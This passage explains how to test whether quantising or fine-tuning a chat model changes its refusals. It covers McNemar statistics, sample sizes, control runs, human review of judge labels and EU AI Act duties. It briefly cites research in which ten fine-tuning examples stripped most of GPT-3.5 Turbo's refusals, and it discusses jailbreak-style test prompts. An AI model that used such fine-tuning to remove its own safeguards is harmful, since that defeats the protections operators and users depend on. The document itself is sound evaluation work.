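The original and modified models should answer the same prompts, so that differences in the difficulty of the prompts don't affect the comparison. Suppose an operator tests 400 harmful requests and gets these results:

| | Modified model refuses | Modified model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model refused | 260 | 40 |
| Original model complied | 10 | 90 |

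The label changed on 50 prompts, or 12.5%. The number of prompts the model complied with rose from 100 to 130, a net increase of 7.5 percentage points.

The McNemar test checks whether the net shift could be due to chance. It ignores the 350 prompts whose labels stayed the same. If the modification had no overall tendency, each of the other 50 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would happen about once in 42,000 times. For a quick approximation, let b and c be the numbers that changed in each direction:

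(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 50 = 18.

Any result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 4.1 to 10.9 points. If the operator had used a different set of 400 prompts for each model and got the same two compliance rates, the interval would have been nearly twice as wide, from 1.2 to 13.8.

If 25 prompts had changed in each direction, the share of changed labels would still be 12.5%, but the net shift would be zero. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) reports that compressing the key-value cache of a 4-billion-weight model to FP8 produced an almost even split. Of 3,380 maths, knowledge and coding answers, 63 changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong.

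A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya treated two versions as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift lay entirely within 5 points of zero. For Llama-3.2-3B in the forced start, the hand-labelled shift was 0.7 points, but its interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so those labels could not rule out a large change in either direction.

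The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the shift and on how many labels change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of d when a share c of the labels change, a test needs approximately

n = 7.85 · c / d².

If 10% of labels change, detecting a 3-point shift takes about 870 prompts and detecting a 1-point shift takes about 7,850. These figures assume independent prompts. A hundred versions of the same jailbreak provide much less information than a hundred different requests.

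### Controls

The test also needs harmless requests, including some worded like jailbreaks, to measure over-refusal. In Kaya's study, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B complied with slightly more jailbreak prompts than the original, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was 8.6 points lower. Together, these results suggest that the build may have become more willing to answer any request worded like a jailbreak.

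The test should also check whether the model can still do its job, and average accuracy isn't enough for this. On Blagojevich and Sunderland's full set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M build of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers had changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. An average can also hide a larger drop in an important area. In the clinical study, 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on HealthBench by 3.0%, but its score on emergencies fell from 0.289 to 0.212.

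Another control is a change that shouldn't matter, such as restarting the server or sending the same prompts in a different order. This measures how many labels flip when nobody has changed the model. A single repeat may give a misleading count. Rane restarted the same server twice and compared each pair of the three runs. The number of answers that flipped between right and wrong ranged from 25 to 62. When he used the most similar pair to set the normal level of variation, his test rejected the third run, although its configuration was identical. Blagojevich and Sunderland had a similar result with a 4-bit model, and their pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 choices.

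Rane recommends at least three control runs, some with the requests reordered. The alternative is to use batch-invariant kernels, which made all his control runs identical but reduced speed by about 4%. Any flip is then due to the change being tested. This helps test the served stack only if the live service also uses those kernels.

An 8-bit build, as in Kaya's study, is a useful control for the overall refusal rate. It is less suitable for measuring the normal number of flips, because rounding to 8 bits causes flips of its own. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, FP8 flipped 51 choices in one model and 39 in the other, while restarting the same FP8 build flipped at most 5.

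### Human checks

A judge model can label thousands of replies, but a person should read every pair in which the label changed, because the judge may have mislabeled one of the replies. The person also needs to read a random sample of the unchanged pairs to look for changes the judge missed.

In the example above, the operator might read all 50 changed pairs and a random 50 of the other 350. Each pair in the random sample represents seven, so two missed flips there would suggest about 14 in the whole test. Kaya used this design for the hand-labelled replies. The judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies in the forced start as harmful, compared with an estimated 38.3% from the human labels.

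The judge and the human disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that the length limit cut off, compared with 12.9% of those that ended on their own. A test should therefore let replies run long enough to show whether the model helps. Kaya was the only human reader, so a second person might have labelled some borderline replies differently.

### How many prompts a rare flip needs

Some changes affect so few requests that an ordinary test will probably miss them. Kadadekar's corrected estimate for batching was a flip rate of about 0.16%. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no flips at that rate is

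(1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20,

or one in five. A 95% chance of seeing at least one flip takes about 1,900 prompts.

When a test finds no flips, the true flip rate is below about 3 divided by the number of prompts, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 prompts, that limit is 0.3%, almost twice the rate in the example. Rane saw no text changes in 3,380 answers with batch-invariant kernels, which gives a limit of 0.09%.

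Testing whether rare flips make a model less safe takes many more prompts. Even if every flip went from refusal to compliance, the McNemar test would reach significance only with at least six flips. At a rate of 0.16%, six flips would take about 3,750 prompts on average, and more would be needed if some flips went the other way. Choosing requests that the model only narrowly refuses would produce flips with fewer prompts but overstate how often ordinary requests flip.

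### Who is responsible for testing a modified model?

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card. Unless the card gives the precision, system prompt, temperature and filters used in those tests, someone who runs a modified version of the model can't judge how far the results apply.

In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. If a developer quantises its own model, the Commission considers the result part of the same model's lifecycle. Developers of models with "systemic risk", generally the most capable ones, must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle, so these duties also cover their own quantised versions.

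When someone other than the original provider modifies a model, they become a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for the modification's computation is one third of that used to train the original model. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, full fine-tuning would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

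The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning will not create a provider's duties. Ordinary quantisation also falls far below the computation threshold. If someone who modifies a model does become a provider, their documentation duties cover only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and test it against attacks. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from August 2026.

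The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's refusals change, since Qi's team removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with 10 training examples. The threshold is only indicative, so someone who made a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could arguably still count as a provider. The guidelines don't discuss such a case, and they aren't legally binding. They also leave some uncertainty about who the provider is when a model is modified through a fine-tuning service, which may depend on whether the company or its customer controls the weights.

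A company that adds its own adapter to someone else's 4-bit build will therefore rarely have a model provider's duty to test the result, although it may have other duties if it offers an AI system. The original developer can't test every such combination and often doesn't know that a particular one exists, so the company that runs the combination is usually the only one able to test it.
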